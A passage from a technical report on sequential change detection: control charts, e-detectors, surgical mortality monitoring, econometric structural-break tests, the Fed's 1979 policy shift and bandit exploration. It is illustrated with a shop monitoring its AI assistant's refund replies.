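The CUSUM detects a one-sigma shift about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and raises fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster when the shift is very large, so engineers often run both.

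### A lower limit on the delay

The delay depends on how different the data look after the change. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this difference. If f₀ is the distribution before the change and f₁ the distribution after it, then

D(f₁‖f₀) = Σ f₁ log(f₁ / f₀)

The sum runs over the possible observations. D is the average amount that each new observation adds to the log-likelihood ratio once the change has happened. Gary Lorden and Tze Leung Lai proved that, when false alarms are rare,

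detection delay ≥ about log(average run length) / D(f₁‖f₀)

The evidence has to reach roughly log(average run length) to be convincing, and it grows by about D per observation. Lorden's 1971 version concerns the average delay when both the history before the change and the moment of the change are the least favourable. Lai's 1998 version uses a less pessimistic measure, proposed by Moshe Pollak, which averages over the histories in which no alarm has yet occurred.

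The methods are optimal in different senses. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) recount in *Quickest Change Detection* that Shewhart and Page wanted easy-to-use schemes, and that the proofs of optimality came later. Lorden showed that the CUSUM reaches his bound as false alarms become rarer. In 1986, Moustakides proved that the CUSUM minimises Lorden's worst-case delay exactly at any permitted rate of false alarms, although Xie and colleagues note that this requires slightly modifying the recursion. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure comes within a constant of the best possible delay on Pollak's measure. The Shewhart chart maximises the probability of detecting a change at the first observation after it.

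Albert Shiryaev's earlier, Bayesian method minimises the average delay for a given probability of false alarm, if the change has a fixed, known probability of occurring at each step. The other results need no assumption about when the change happens. In their exact forms, all these results assume independent observations and an abrupt switch from one known distribution to another.

### How long the refund shop would wait

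Suppose the shop accepts one false alarm per 10,000 judgements, or one every 100 days. The logarithm of 10,000 is 9.21. If the success rate falls from 90% to 80%, the divergence is

0.8 log(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.1) = 0.0444

The formula gives a delay of 9.21 / 0.0444, or about 207 judgements. That is about two days, during which the assistant answers about 20,000 requests.

If the rate falls only to 88%, the divergence is 0.0021, and the formula gives a delay of about 4,400 judgements, or 44 days. This fall is one-fifth as large as the ten-point fall but takes about 21 times as long to detect. Making false alarms ten times rarer has a much smaller effect, adding only about 52 judgements to the delay for the ten-point fall.

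These first-order figures include only the part of the delay that dominates when false alarms are extremely rare. They are close to what the shop would get if it set its CUSUM threshold at log 10,000, which guarantees an average run length of at least 10,000 without any simulation. But that threshold is cautious, and the actual run length for the ten-point chart would average hundreds of thousands of judgements. If engineers lowered the threshold until false alarms averaged one per 10,000 judgements, the delays would be about 110 judgements for the ten-point fall and 1,100 for the two-point fall, according to standard approximations. The textbook CUSUM is also faster than the formula predicts, needing 10.4 measurements to detect a one-sigma shift instead of 12.3.

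Detection takes much longer when the change affects only some requests. Suppose the new criterion applies only to business customers, who make 5% of requests, and their success rate falls from 90% to 80%. The overall rate falls to 89.5%, which gives a divergence of 0.000137 and a first-order delay of about 67,000 judgements, or nearly two years. A lower threshold could cut the delay to about 4,100 judgements, but false alarms would then come every 10,000 judgements, so an alarm would be only weak evidence of a change.

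A separate chart for business customers would need about 207 judgements of their requests to detect the change, which would take 41 days at five a day. The shop could divide all its requests into 20 groups of this size and give each group its own chart. If each chart raised one false alarm per 10,000 of its own judgements, the 20 charts together would raise one every 100 days, the same as the single pooled chart. If reviewers judged 20 business requests a day instead of five, detection would take about ten days.

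### What breaks the guarantees

The shop usually won't know the size of the change in advance. In lecture slides on *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) explains that a CUSUM has to target one size of shift and is slower for others. The shop's chart could almost completely miss a smaller change. With the scores for a fall from 90% to 80%, W tends to climb only if the success rate drops below about 85.5%. At 88%, W keeps falling back towards zero, and the chart raises an alarm only after an unlucky run of failures.

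One remedy, the generalised likelihood ratio, uses whichever size of change best fits the data at each moment. Xie and colleagues note that it usually can't be computed by updating a single number, as the CUSUM can, so engineers often limit it to a recent window of data. Another remedy averages the likelihood ratio over many possible sizes. With almost any choice of weights, a chart based on this average has the same first-order delay as one designed for the true size.

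Estimating the baseline causes further errors. If the shop estimates its normal success rate from ten days of judgements, the standard error is about one percentage point, half the two-point fall it might want to detect. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* illustrates one correction, which is to widen the control limits. For an EWMA with a baseline of 100 observations, the limits had to be widened from 2.94 to 3.38 standard deviations to give a 90% chance of achieving the intended average run length of 465. According to the chapter, limits that are too narrow lead people to adjust a process that has not changed, which makes its output more variable.

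Verdicts from the same day may also depend on each other. A courier's breakdown could cause many failures at once, or one strict reviewer could judge most of the cases. A correlation of only 0.02 between verdicts on the same day raises the standard deviation of the daily count from 3 to about 5. The Shewhart chart would then raise a false alarm every few weeks instead of once in 500 days. Lai extended the CUSUM and its asymptotic optimality to dependent data, but the user needs a model of how each observation depends on the earlier ones.

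Many criteria change gradually. If reviewers adopt the new rule one by one and the success rate falls by one percentage point a week, it takes two weeks to drop from 90% to 88%, and even that drop is slow to detect. Most of the delay would come from waiting for the change to grow, which the bound for abrupt changes doesn't include.

### What an average run length can hide

A chart with an average run length of 10,000 judgements can raise a false alarm well before the 10,000th. For a standard chart, the time until a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of a false alarm is about 10% within the first 1,000 judgements and 63% within the first 10,000.

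Other rules can have the same average run length but a much higher risk of early false alarms. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, describes a rule with an average run length of 4 that raises a false alarm after one observation with probability one half, and after seven observations otherwise. The shop could similarly reach an average of 10,000 by tossing a coin and raising the alarm after one judgement for heads and after 19,999 for tails. Ramdas credits a 2008 paper by Yajun Mei with stressing that a large average can hide a substantial risk of early false alarms.

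People sometimes choose this trade-off deliberately. Ramdas also considers a Shewhart chart with an average run length of 100 and a lower threshold for the first observation, where the chance of a false alarm is 10%. If a one-sigma shift is present from the start, this chart detects it at the first observation 39% of the time, compared with 9% for a chart with a constant threshold. However, its worst-case delay is 11.5 observations instead of 10.8. A chart like this might suit a shop that has just changed its assistant and wants to know quickly whether something went wrong.

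A stricter standard limits the probability that a false alarm ever happens. To meet it, a monitor needs more evidence to raise an alarm the longer it runs. According to *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026), the extra delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. In the paper's setting, where the baseline is unknown, the average delay is infinite because there is always some chance that the monitor never raises an alarm. Saha and Ramdas therefore give a bound on the delay that holds with high probability.

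### Tests as bets

Statisticians have also developed tests that need fewer assumptions, by treating evidence as money won by betting. In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) imagine a sceptic who starts with one unit of money and bets against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, no bet makes a profit on average. Because the sceptic also can't go into debt, a large gain is evidence that the hypothesis is false.

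Suppose the shop's hypothesis is that the success rate is at least 90%. The sceptic starts with €1 and stakes everything on each verdict. A failure doubles the money, and a success reduces it to eight-ninths. At a success rate of exactly 90%, the average return on €1 is

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1

The bet is therefore fair at 90% and loses money on average at any higher rate. At 80%, the average return is €1.11.

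Ville's inequality limits how often the sceptic can get rich by luck:

P(the money ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

If the hypothesis is true, the chance of ever turning €1 into €20 is at most 5%, however many bets the sceptic makes. The test is therefore anytime-valid, meaning the shop can check the total after every verdict and stop whenever it likes. The repeated significance test in Li's comparison did not have this guarantee.

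The payoffs, 2 and 8/9, are the likelihood ratios from before, so the logarithm of the sceptic's money is the running total in Wald's test. When there is one specific alternative, these bets maximise the average growth of that logarithm. The betting argument needs weaker assumptions than Wald's test, because it requires only that the next case has at most a 10% chance of failure, given everything that has happened so far. The verdicts don't have to be independent, and the success rate can vary as long as it stays at or above 90%.

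The condition still has to hold on bad days. If a courier's breakdown raises the chance of failure to 15%, the hypothesis is false that day, and the guarantee no longer applies to an alarm.

### From bets to change detectors

A sceptic who starts betting too early has the same problem as Wald's running total. After 1,000 judgements at the normal rate, the sceptic would have almost nothing left of the original €1 and would need a long time to win it back after a change.

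Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023) address this in *E-detectors* by starting a new €1 bet at every observation and adding up the money from all of them. After n observations, the sceptic has put in €n. If nothing has changed, the total M should not exceed that amount on average. An e-detector is any non-negative running quantity M that satisfies

E[M at time τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every rule τ that decides when to stop using only the data so far. If the shop raises an alarm when M reaches 10,000, then M is at least 10,000 at that moment, so the average number of judgements before a false alarm must also be at least 10,000. The proof works for any threshold, not only in the limit of very rare false alarms.

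With the shop's bets, this total follows the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion exactly. Shin and colleagues also give a version that corresponds to the CUSUM. If the size of the change is unknown, the shop can average several e-detectors that use different bets, because the average is also an e-detector.

Shin and colleagues tried their method on the American basketball team the Cleveland Cavaliers. They used the point difference in each game from 2010 to 2018 and assumed only that it never exceeded 80. They set the monitor to detect a change from an average of −1 or worse to an average above 1, with an average run length of at least 1,000 games, more than ten seasons. It raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James had returned to the team. The researchers chose this one example knowing the team's history, but a standard probability model for these scores would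 have been hard to find.

In August 2026, Ramdas worked out exactly what e-detectors guarantee. With a threshold of b, the chance of a false alarm within the first t observations is at most t/b. For the shop, the chance is at most 1% in the first 100 judgements, which rules out the coin toss. A similar limit applies if people decide as they go how long to monitor. Ramdas also proved the converse, that any alarm rule obeying this more general limit is equivalent to an e-detector with a threshold.

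Rules that control only the average run length correspond to a broader class, which Ramdas calls weak e-detectors, and the averaging trick can fail for them. The universality proofs are useful in practice because they show that a designer who wants this protection against early false alarms loses nothing by using only e-detectors. They don't provide a new way to build monitors, because they turn each alarm rule into a quantity that is 0 before the alarm and b afterwards.

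In July 2026, Saha and Ramdas removed the need to specify the normal success rate. Their monitor raises an alarm only when the evidence against every possible constant rate is strong enough. For a change in a success rate, the method can still reach the best first-order delay, provided the change comes late enough. If the shop's criterion changed on the first day, the monitor would have nothing to compare the new rate with. Econometricians also have tests with boundaries that allow for repeated looks at the data.

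### Bristol heart surgery and Harold Shipman

Medical records offer a test of these methods on real failures. Too many babies died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in the 1980s and 1990s. Over a similar period, Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered many of his patients. In both cases, the raw number of deaths also depended on how ill or old the patients were.

A risk-adjusted chart gives each patient an expected probability of death, p. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgical performance, gives the scores for a CUSUM that looks for an R-fold increase in the odds of death:

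- if the patient dies, log(R / (1 − p + Rp))
- if the patient survives, log(1 / (1 − p + Rp))

With R = 2, the death of a patient with a 2% risk adds 0.67, and the death of a patient with a 20% risk adds 0.51. Survival subtracts 0.02 for the first patient and 0.18 for the second. The refund shop could use the same formula with failures in place of deaths. If it expects 5% of easy requests and 30% of hard ones to fail, and those rates are right, input drift towards hard requests would not by itself push the chart upwards.

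Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied a risk-adjusted version of Wald's test to old records. For Bristol, they used deaths among babies under one year old who had heart surgery between 1984 and 1995. With reasonable thresholds, the test could have raised an alarm after the 1991 national register of cardiac surgery was published. For Shipman, they used deaths among his patients aged 65 and over between 1979 and 1997. The alarm could have come in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and on which doctors they compared him with. They also applied the test to the records of a team of heart surgeons in London and found no significant departure from the expected death rate.

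The 12-year range for Shipman shows how much the baseline matters, even when the change is extreme. The researchers also knew what had happened in Bristol and in Shipman's practice before they ran the tests. Someone monitoring at the time would have had to choose the data, the comparison and the thresholds in advance.

A live system would also have had to monitor other doctors, most of whom had done nothing wrong. *Following Shipman* (2003) applied CUSUM charts to deaths between 1993 and 1999 among the patients of 1,009 family doctors in five English health authorities. Thirty-three doctors, including Shipman, crossed the threshold. Evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later public inquiry into the deaths of babies at an English hospital, puts the number at 12, possibly because it uses a different threshold. According to that evidence, only the extra deaths among Shipman's patients remained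 unexplained after investigation. The other 11 doctors worked in areas with more care homes for the elderly than average, which explained the extra deaths among their patients.

*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied a risk-adjusted Wald test to 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts between 2002 and 2007 and compared the alerts with the state's existing reports. The test looked for hospitals where the odds of death within 30 days were at least twice as high as expected. Over 83 hospital-years, it raised six alerts at three hospitals, while the state's reports identified five cases at two hospitals. The study treated the state's reports as correct, so it could not show whether an extra alert was a false alarm or a problem the state had missed.

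English hospitals have used such charts on live data since 2007. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes a system that applies CUSUM charts to deaths for 122 diagnoses and procedures and sends hospitals monthly alerts. The system grew out of work for the Bristol inquiry. Soon after it started, its alerts helped trigger the first investigation into Stafford Hospital, where later inquiries found severe failings in care.

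Running many charts multiplies the false alarms. In *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012) discuss this problem for a regulator that monitored more than 200,000 indicators at once. If each indicator produced one false alarm per 10,000 updates, updating them all once would produce about 20 false alarms.

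## Econometric tests for structural change, and changes in a policymaker's aims

Economists have the refund shop's problem with far less data, since a quarterly series gives them only four observations a year. They usually want to know whether a relationship, such as the one between unemployment and inflation, has changed. They call a lasting change a structural break, and they have worked out how to keep checking for breaks without making a false alarm inevitable. They have also argued for decades about whether the US central bank changed its aims in 1979, when outsiders could see its decisions but not the priorities behind them.

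### Finding a break in past data

A regression predicts one quantity from others. For example, the shop could predict each day's success rate from the share of hard requests. A test for structural change checks whether the numbers in the formula have changed. The older tests are retrospective, meaning that the data set is complete before anyone runs the test.

Gregory Chow's 1960 test requires the analyst to name the date of the break in advance. The analyst fits the regression separately before and after that date and checks whether the two fits differ by more than chance would explain. The result is a yes or no for that date only. In 1993, Donald Andrews published a test that does not require a known date. It checks every date except those near the ends of the data and uses the strongest result. Its threshold is higher than Chow's because the strongest of many results is often large by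 chance. In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to multiple breaks. Their method estimates the number of breaks and their dates, with a confidence interval for each date.

Brown, Durbin and Evans assumed much less in 1975. In their test, the analyst predicts each observation from the earlier ones and keeps a running total of the errors. If the total crosses either of two boundaries, the relationship has probably changed at some point.

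*Multivariate methods for monitoring structural change* (Groen, Kapetanios and Price, 2009) compares these tests from a central bank's point of view. The tests of Chow, Andrews, and Bai and Perron work well only when the break has the form they assume. They also need observations from after the break, typically 10% to 15% of the sample, so with a year of daily data the shop would have to wait five to eight weeks. The Brown–Durbin–Evans test can detect more kinds of break and has no waiting period, but it often misses real breaks and gives little information about their cause.

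The date of a break can remain uncertain even when all the data are available. *Monitoring Parameter Constancy with Endogenous Regressors* (Kurozumi, 2016) applied Bai and Perron's method to the relationship between inflation and unemployment in Japan, using monthly data from 1981 to 2012, and found breaks in May 1994 and September 2007. The 95% confidence interval for the later break ran from December 2006 to November 2008, almost two years.

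### Why repeating the test fails

If the shop ran 100 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, point out that an analyst who reruns a one-shot test whenever new data arrive will, with probability one, eventually find a break that does not exist. Each test reuses the earlier data, so false alarms accumulate more slowly than they would if the tests were independent, but they still keep accumulating.

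This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm. An ordinary test divides the sum of n random errors by √n and compares the result with a fixed threshold, such as 1.96 standard deviations. At any one moment, the scaled sum has a 5% probability of being past that threshold by chance alone. Over an unlimited run, however, its peaks grow roughly as √(2 log log n). This growth is extremely slow but has no limit, so the scaled sum eventually crosses any fixed threshold. In practice this can happen soon, as repeated testing in Li's experiment showed with a false-alarm rate of 75%.

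### A boundary that widens with time

Chu and colleagues replaced the fixed threshold with a boundary that moves outwards as monitoring continues. Their method needs a training period of m observations during which the relationship is stable. The analyst estimates the regression once, on those observations, and uses it to predict every later one. If nothing changes, the prediction errors fluctuate around zero. Ghezzi, Rossi and Trapani (2024) explain in *Fast Online Changepoint Detection* that after a break the errors tend to fall on one side of zero, so their running total starts to drift.

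That running total is the detector. After k new observations it is

Q(k) = Σ (observed − predicted)

Fremdt (2013), in *Page's Sequential Procedure for Change-Point Detection in Time Series Regression*, uses a boundary that Horváth and colleagues proposed in 2004 as a simpler alternative to the original. The monitor raises an alarm when

|Q(k)| > c · σ · √m · (1 + k/m) · (k / (k + m))^γ

The analyst estimates σ, the standard deviation of the errors, from the training period. The constant c sets the chance of a false alarm. The analyst also chooses γ, which must be at least 0 and less than ½. A larger γ makes the boundary tighter at the start and looser later.

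Suppose the shop trains on 100 days of judgements, averaging 90 successes a day with a standard deviation of 3, and sets γ to 0. For a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, c is about 2.24. The boundary is 67 successes at the start, 134 after 100 days and 403 after 500 days.

Much of the widening allows for a small error in the baseline. An average based on 100 days has a standard error of 0.3 successes a day. If the true average is 89.7 and the shop believes it is 90, the running total will fall by 150 over 500 days even if the system doesn't change.

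### How the size and timing of a break affect the delay

If we ignore chance variation, a fall from 90 successes a day to 80 at the very start of monitoring pushes the shop's total over the boundary in about 7 days. A fall to 88 takes about 51 days. If the falls come after 500 days without a change, they take about 43 and 304 days to push the total over, because the boundary is then six times as far away.

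For breaks soon after the training period, Kurozumi gives a general approximation:

delay ≈ (c σ m^(½ − γ) / |δ|)^(1 / (1 − γ))

where δ is the shift in the average prediction error. With γ at 0, a shift half as large takes twice as long to detect. With γ close to ½, it takes almost four times as long. A long training period also has a cost. With γ at 0, four times as much training data doubles the delay for an early break, because the boundary starts further out, although it then widens more slowly.

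Late breaks cause another difficulty. After 500 quiet days, chance and baseline error will typically have moved the shop's total about 160 away from zero. If it happens to stand at +160 when the success rate drops, the new failures must first cancel that surplus, which adds about 17 days to the delay for the ten-point fall. Fremdt's remedy borrows the idea behind Page's CUSUM. The monitor measures the current total from the most distant value it has had since monitoring began:

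max |Q(k) − Q(i)| over all i from 0 to k

A lucky run before the break can then no longer hide the drop.

Fremdt compared the two versions on 5,000 simulated series with 200 training observations, a 10% false-alarm limit and γ set to 0. The break shifted the average by about 0.7 standard deviations. The table gives the delay as a number of observations.

| Observations monitored before the break | Ordinary total, median | Page version, median | Ordinary total, slowest quarter above | Page version, slowest quarter above |
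|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 48 | 60 | 60 |
| 200 | 95 | 79 | 131 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 293 | 256 | 412 | 313 |

The Page version mainly prevents very long delays. It still takes about five times as long to detect the latest break as the earliest. Changing γ shortens the delay for one but lengthens it for the other. Setting γ to 0.49 cut the median delay from 48 to 17 observations for the earliest break but raised it from 256 to 430 for the latest.

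Since nobody knows when a break will come, Ghezzi and colleagues run monitors with several values of γ at once and raise an alarm if any of them crosses its boundary. They set the thresholds to control the overall risk of a false alarm. Leisch, Hornik and Kuan (2000) based their monitor on estimates from a moving window of data, which requires the analyst to choose the window's width. In their simulations, it compared favourably with one of Chu and colleagues' tests when the change came late.

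Fremdt also tried the monitors on American share prices, after training them on 600 trading days up to October 2006. For one portfolio, a retrospective analysis dated the break to 24 July 2007, as the financial crisis was beginning. The Page version raised an alarm on 30 October and the ordinary version on 3 December.

For another portfolio, neither version raised an alarm, but monitors of the squared errors did. A running total of errors responds only if the break shifts the average error, so it would miss a new rule whose effects on different requests cancel out. Squared errors can reveal such a change, but they also grow when the data just become noisier, which Fremdt thinks happened with this portfolio.

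### A fixed risk of ever raising a false alarm

These monitors meet the stricter standard of limiting the chance that a false alarm ever occurs, while a control chart usually limits only the average run length. With an average run length of 10,000 judgements, the shop's chart would produce about 18 false alarms in five years, whereas the econometric monitor would have a 5% chance of producing any.

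In exchange, the shop waits longer to detect a change. The chart detects a ten-point fall in about two days, whenever it happens, while the econometric monitor takes about 43 days if the fall comes after 500 quiet days. Fremdt (2013), in *Asymptotic Distribution of the Delay Time in Page's Sequential Procedure*, recounts that Chu and colleagues accepted the delay because in economics it often costs nothing to keep observing while the relationship is stable, so there is no reason to tolerate regular false alarms. A company that answers 10,000 requests a day under an outdated rule might well prefer the chart.

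The shop could restart the monitor every few months with a fresh training period, which would keep the boundary close. But each restart brings another 5% risk of a false alarm, and after 20 restarts the chance of at least one would be about 64%. A fresh training period could also include the change, and the new rule would then become part of the monitor's baseline.

The 5% false-alarm rate is exact only in the limit of a long training period, unlike the guarantees for tests based on betting. In Kurozumi's simulations with 50 training observations and strong dependence between successive values of the predictor, a monitor set to a 5% rate raised false alarms in 10% to 12% of runs.

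Groen and colleagues tried to increase statistical power by monitoring many series together. They applied their method to about 80 components of the UK retail price index from 2001. Monitoring the overall index revealed no break, while monitoring the components together indicated a possible break in 2005. They call the evidence "not overwhelming" and found no sign of a break in the version of the index that the Bank of England targeted for much of the period. The refund shop could monitor its different kinds of request together in the same way.

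Kurozumi's Japanese data include a publicly known change in policy aims. A monitor trained on data from 1995 to 2004 raised an alarm in June 2008, nine months after the estimated break of September 2007. Kurozumi then retrained it on data from 2009 to 2012 and monitored the period after January 2013, when the Bank of Japan introduced a 2% inflation target, but it raised no alarm. The monitor tracked the relationship between inflation and unemployment, and a central bank can adopt a new target without changing that relationship, at least for some time.

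### Inferring a central bank's aims from its interest rates

A more direct approach is to study the decisions themselves. Economists often summarise a central bank's behaviour with a simple rule:

target interest rate = A + B × expected inflation + C × output gap

The output gap is the difference between what the economy is producing and what it can sustain. If B is above 1, the bank raises its interest rate by more than the rise in expected inflation. This makes borrowing more expensive, adjusted for inflation, which tends to slow price rises. If B is below 1, borrowing becomes cheaper, adjusted for inflation, as inflation rises.

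The rule describes how the bank responds to what it sees. In the refund shop's terms, that is the assistant's way of replying, and the criterion behind it remains hidden. The inflation target appears only inside A:

A = r − (B − 1) × inflation target

where r is the real interest rate that keeps the economy in balance. Suppose B is 1.5 and A is 1. A target of 2% fits if r is 2%, and a target of 4% fits if r is 3%. The interest-rate decisions cannot show which is correct. Machine-learning researchers who infer people's goals from their actions run into the same ambiguity.

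### What changed in 1979?

US inflation rose from the mid-1960s and reached about 10% in 1980. Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in 1979, and inflation had fallen to around 4% by mid-1983. Clarida, Galí and Gertler (2000), in *Monetary Policy Rules and Macroeconomic Stability*, estimated the interest-rate rule before and after his appointment and found that policy became much more sensitive to expected inflation. Their estimates of B before Volcker were 0.75 to 0.80, depending on the version of the paper, so the Fed had been letting real interest rates fall as expected inflation rose. An NBER summary (1998), *Sound Monetary Policy Supports a Healthy Economy*, quotes their conclusion that controlling inflation became "the organizing focus of monetary policy" only under Volcker, which would mean that the Fed's priorities had changed.

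Orphanides (2001), in *Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation*, challenged this using different data. Clarida and colleagues had used figures that statisticians compiled and revised later. Orphanides used the forecasts that Fed staff had given policymakers at the time, from 1966 to 1995. With these forecasts, the estimated B before Volcker was 1.64, about twice the earlier estimate, and it was only slightly higher afterwards.

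The two data sets differ because policymakers in the 1970s were slow to recognise that productivity growth had slowed, so they believed the economy had far more room to grow than it did. In the staff forecasts, high expected inflation tended to coincide with a large apparent shortfall in production, with a correlation of −0.54. This apparent shortfall was a reason to lower interest rates even when inflation was a reason to raise them. In the revised figures the correlation is only 0.04, so an analyst who uses them sees the low interest rates but not the policymakers' reason for them. When Orphanides checked this by leaving the output gap out of the rule, the estimate of B dropped from 1.64 to 0.94.

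The misjudgement could also have made the Fed's inflation target look higher than it was. Before mid-1979, policymakers' estimates of the output gap were wrong by 4.9 percentage points on average. Orphanides calculates that a Fed aiming for 2% inflation with the policy rule of that period would have pushed inflation above 6%. Someone who judged the Fed's aims from its results would have concluded that it accepted inflation that high.

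According to Orphanides, C did change, with the Fed responding more than twice as strongly to the output gap before Volcker as after. When Orphanides tested the terms of the rule one at a time, only this difference was statistically significant. A joint test of all the terms gave borderline results. Orphanides was surprised that A did not change significantly either, since a new inflation target would normally have changed it.

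Even the change in C need not mean that the Fed had come to care less about production. Volcker's Fed may have kept its old aims but learned to distrust its estimates of the output gap. Orphanides describes a policymaker who values stable inflation and stable output equally. If this policymaker knew the output gap perfectly, the best value of C/(B − 1), which measures how strongly policy reacts to the gap, would be 0.84. With measurement errors like those of the 1980s and early 1990s, the best value would be 0.47, even though the policymaker's aims are the same.

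Other economists doubt that policy was the main cause of the calmer economy that followed. Orphanides cites some who emphasise smaller shocks and others who credit better information technology. These explanations correspond roughly to input drift and outcome drift in the refund shop. They could account for steadier inflation even if the Fed's rule had stayed the same, so the improvement is weak evidence of new aims. Estimating the rule is a more direct test, because it compares decisions made in response to similar forecasts, but the result depends on the form assumed for the rule. Orphanides notes that Christopher Sims and Ray Fair, who used different forms, found only weak evidence of a policy change under Volcker.

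### How quickly people recognised the new target

Businesses and workers in the 1980s had to judge whether the Fed's aims had changed while events were still unfolding, because they set prices and wages partly by the inflation they expected. Volcker had announced a major policy shift in October 1979, but the Fed gave no numerical target for inflation. It raised its interest rate by about six percentage points by April 1980, cut it quickly when the economy shrank, and didn't start raising it again until late that year.

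Erceg and Levin (2000), in *Imperfect Credibility and Inflation Persistence*, built a model of how people learn in this situation. People in the model know the Fed's rule, so they can work out from each interest-rate decision what inflation target the Fed seems to be pursuing that quarter. They cannot tell whether a change in that target is lasting or temporary. Each quarter they revise their estimate of the lasting target by a fixed share of the surprise:

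new estimate = old estimate + 0.13 × (apparent target − old estimate)

This is a Kalman filter, a standard method for separating a lasting signal from noise, with a gain of 0.13. The best gain depends on the variance of lasting changes relative to temporary ones, and 0.13 implies that in a typical quarter the lasting changes have only about 2% of the variance of the temporary ones. People who had seen many false starts therefore had good reason to revise their beliefs slowly.

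With this gain, people's estimate of the target reflects about 43% of a change after one year, 67% after two and 89% after four. If the target drops from 10% to 4%, they still estimate it at about 7.4% after one year and 6% after two. These figures assume that no temporary disturbances affect later decisions.

Erceg and Levin chose the gain to match professional forecasts of inflation from late 1980 to 1985, so they fitted the slow learning to the data. From 1981 to 1985, forecasters overestimated inflation by more than 1.5 percentage points on average. The output lost for each percentage point of lower inflation is a better check on the model, because the model was not fitted to it. The model gives a loss of 1.6% of a year's output, and Erceg and Levin's estimate from the actual data is 1.7%. If people in the model know the new target at once, inflation falls to 4% within a year and output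 recovers quickly. If they have to learn it, only half of the fall in inflation happens in the first year.

The model assumes that forecasters responded slowly because they took time to recognise a new aim. They may instead have understood what Volcker wanted but doubted that the Fed would keep fighting inflation through a deep recession, especially after its retreat in 1980. Erceg and Levin accept that such doubts were reasonable, but their Kalman filter cannot separate doubt from failure to notice, since both make people slow to revise their forecasts. In a related model by Söderström, a central bank can speed up the learning somewhat by reacting more forcefully when inflation leaves the target.

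### An announced change that few households noticed

In August 2020, the Fed announced a new criterion. Until then it had aimed for 2% inflation regardless of past misses. Under the new strategy, called average inflation targeting, it would allow inflation above 2% for a while after a period below that level, so that inflation averaged 2%.

*Average Inflation Targeting and Household Expectations* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and colleagues, 2023) uses a daily survey of American households, begun in March 2020, to compare answers from just before and just after the Federal Reserve announced average inflation targeting. Slightly more people said they had heard news about monetary policy after the announcement, but the increase faded within days. People who had heard the news were no more likely than others to identify the new strategy correctly. A year later, most households were still unaware of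 it.

Many Americans had not known the Fed's old strategy either, so they had nothing to compare a new one with. Weber (2023) reports that when researchers asked 25,000 Americans in 2018 what inflation rate the Fed was aiming for, fewer than 20% gave an answer near 2%.

In an experiment, Coibion and colleagues also explained average inflation targeting to some households, chosen at random, and traditional inflation targeting to others. Both groups changed their expectations by about the same amount, which suggests that the difference between the strategies meant little to people even when it was explained.

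*Would Households Understand Average Inflation Targeting?* reports a more encouraging result from a survey experiment that also measured trust in the European Central Bank. Participants who were told about the Fed's strategy raised their inflation expectations significantly. When they were also told about near-term inflation, they adjusted their expectations in the direction the central bank would want, particularly if they trusted it. The experiment told these participants about the new strategy, whereas most of the American households had to learn about it from the news.

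## When the system's own decisions hide the change

Economists could see every interest-rate decision the Fed made, even if they disagreed about the aims behind it, but reviewers at the refund shop see only how the replies the assistant sends turn out. If the assistant has stopped sending a certain kind of reply, a new criterion can make that reply the right one without affecting the reviewers' verdicts.

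### The cost of trying the other reply

Suppose the assistant can send a short reply or a longer one that gives the expected payment date. Under the old rule, short replies succeed 80% of the time and long ones 60%, so the assistant settles on short ones. Under the new rule, long replies would succeed 90% of the time. Short replies still succeed 80% of the time, because as many of them change from success to failure as from failure to success. The assistant keeps sending short replies and its success rate stays at 80%, so its overseers see no sign that it could reach 90% with long ones.

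Mathematicians call a repeated choice between options with unknown success rates a bandit problem, after the slot machine. They measure performance by regret, the number of successes lost by not always choosing the option that is currently best. The simplest protection against missing a change is forced exploration, trying the apparently worse option in a fixed share of cases.

If the shop accepts one false alarm per 10,000 verdicts on long replies, the first-order formula for control charts gives a delay of about 41 such verdicts in detecting a rise from 60% to 90%. If every reply gets a verdict, the delay in requests is about 41 divided by the share of replies that are long.

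| Share of long replies | Delay, in requests | Successes lost per 10,000 requests before the change | Successes lost during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 410 | 200 | 37 |
| 1% | 4,100 | 20 | 406 |
| 0.1% | 41,000 | 2 | 4,096 |

If the change comes after 10,000 requests, exploring in about 4.5% of cases gives the smallest total loss, roughly 180 successes. If it comes after a million, the best share is about 0.45% and the loss is about 1,800. The total loss grows only tenfold when the change comes a hundred times later, but the delay in detecting the change also grows tenfold, from about 900 requests to 9,000.

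The same square root appears in general results. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, proved that every algorithm faces some problem with A options, N changes and T rounds where its regret is at least on the order of √(ANT). They also give the delay for any number of options:

delay in rounds = verdicts the detector needs × (A / α), with A / α rounded up

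Here α is the share of rounds that the system spends on forced exploration, divided equally among the options.

### Why efficient learners stop looking

Standard bandit algorithms already explore, but they do so less over time. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm adds a bonus to each option's average result and picks the option with the highest total. An option's bonus shrinks as the algorithm tries it more often. With an efficient version called klUCB, the assistant would send about 90 long replies in its first 10,000 requests but only about 130 in its first million. By the millionth request, it would send a long reply about once every 100,000 requests.

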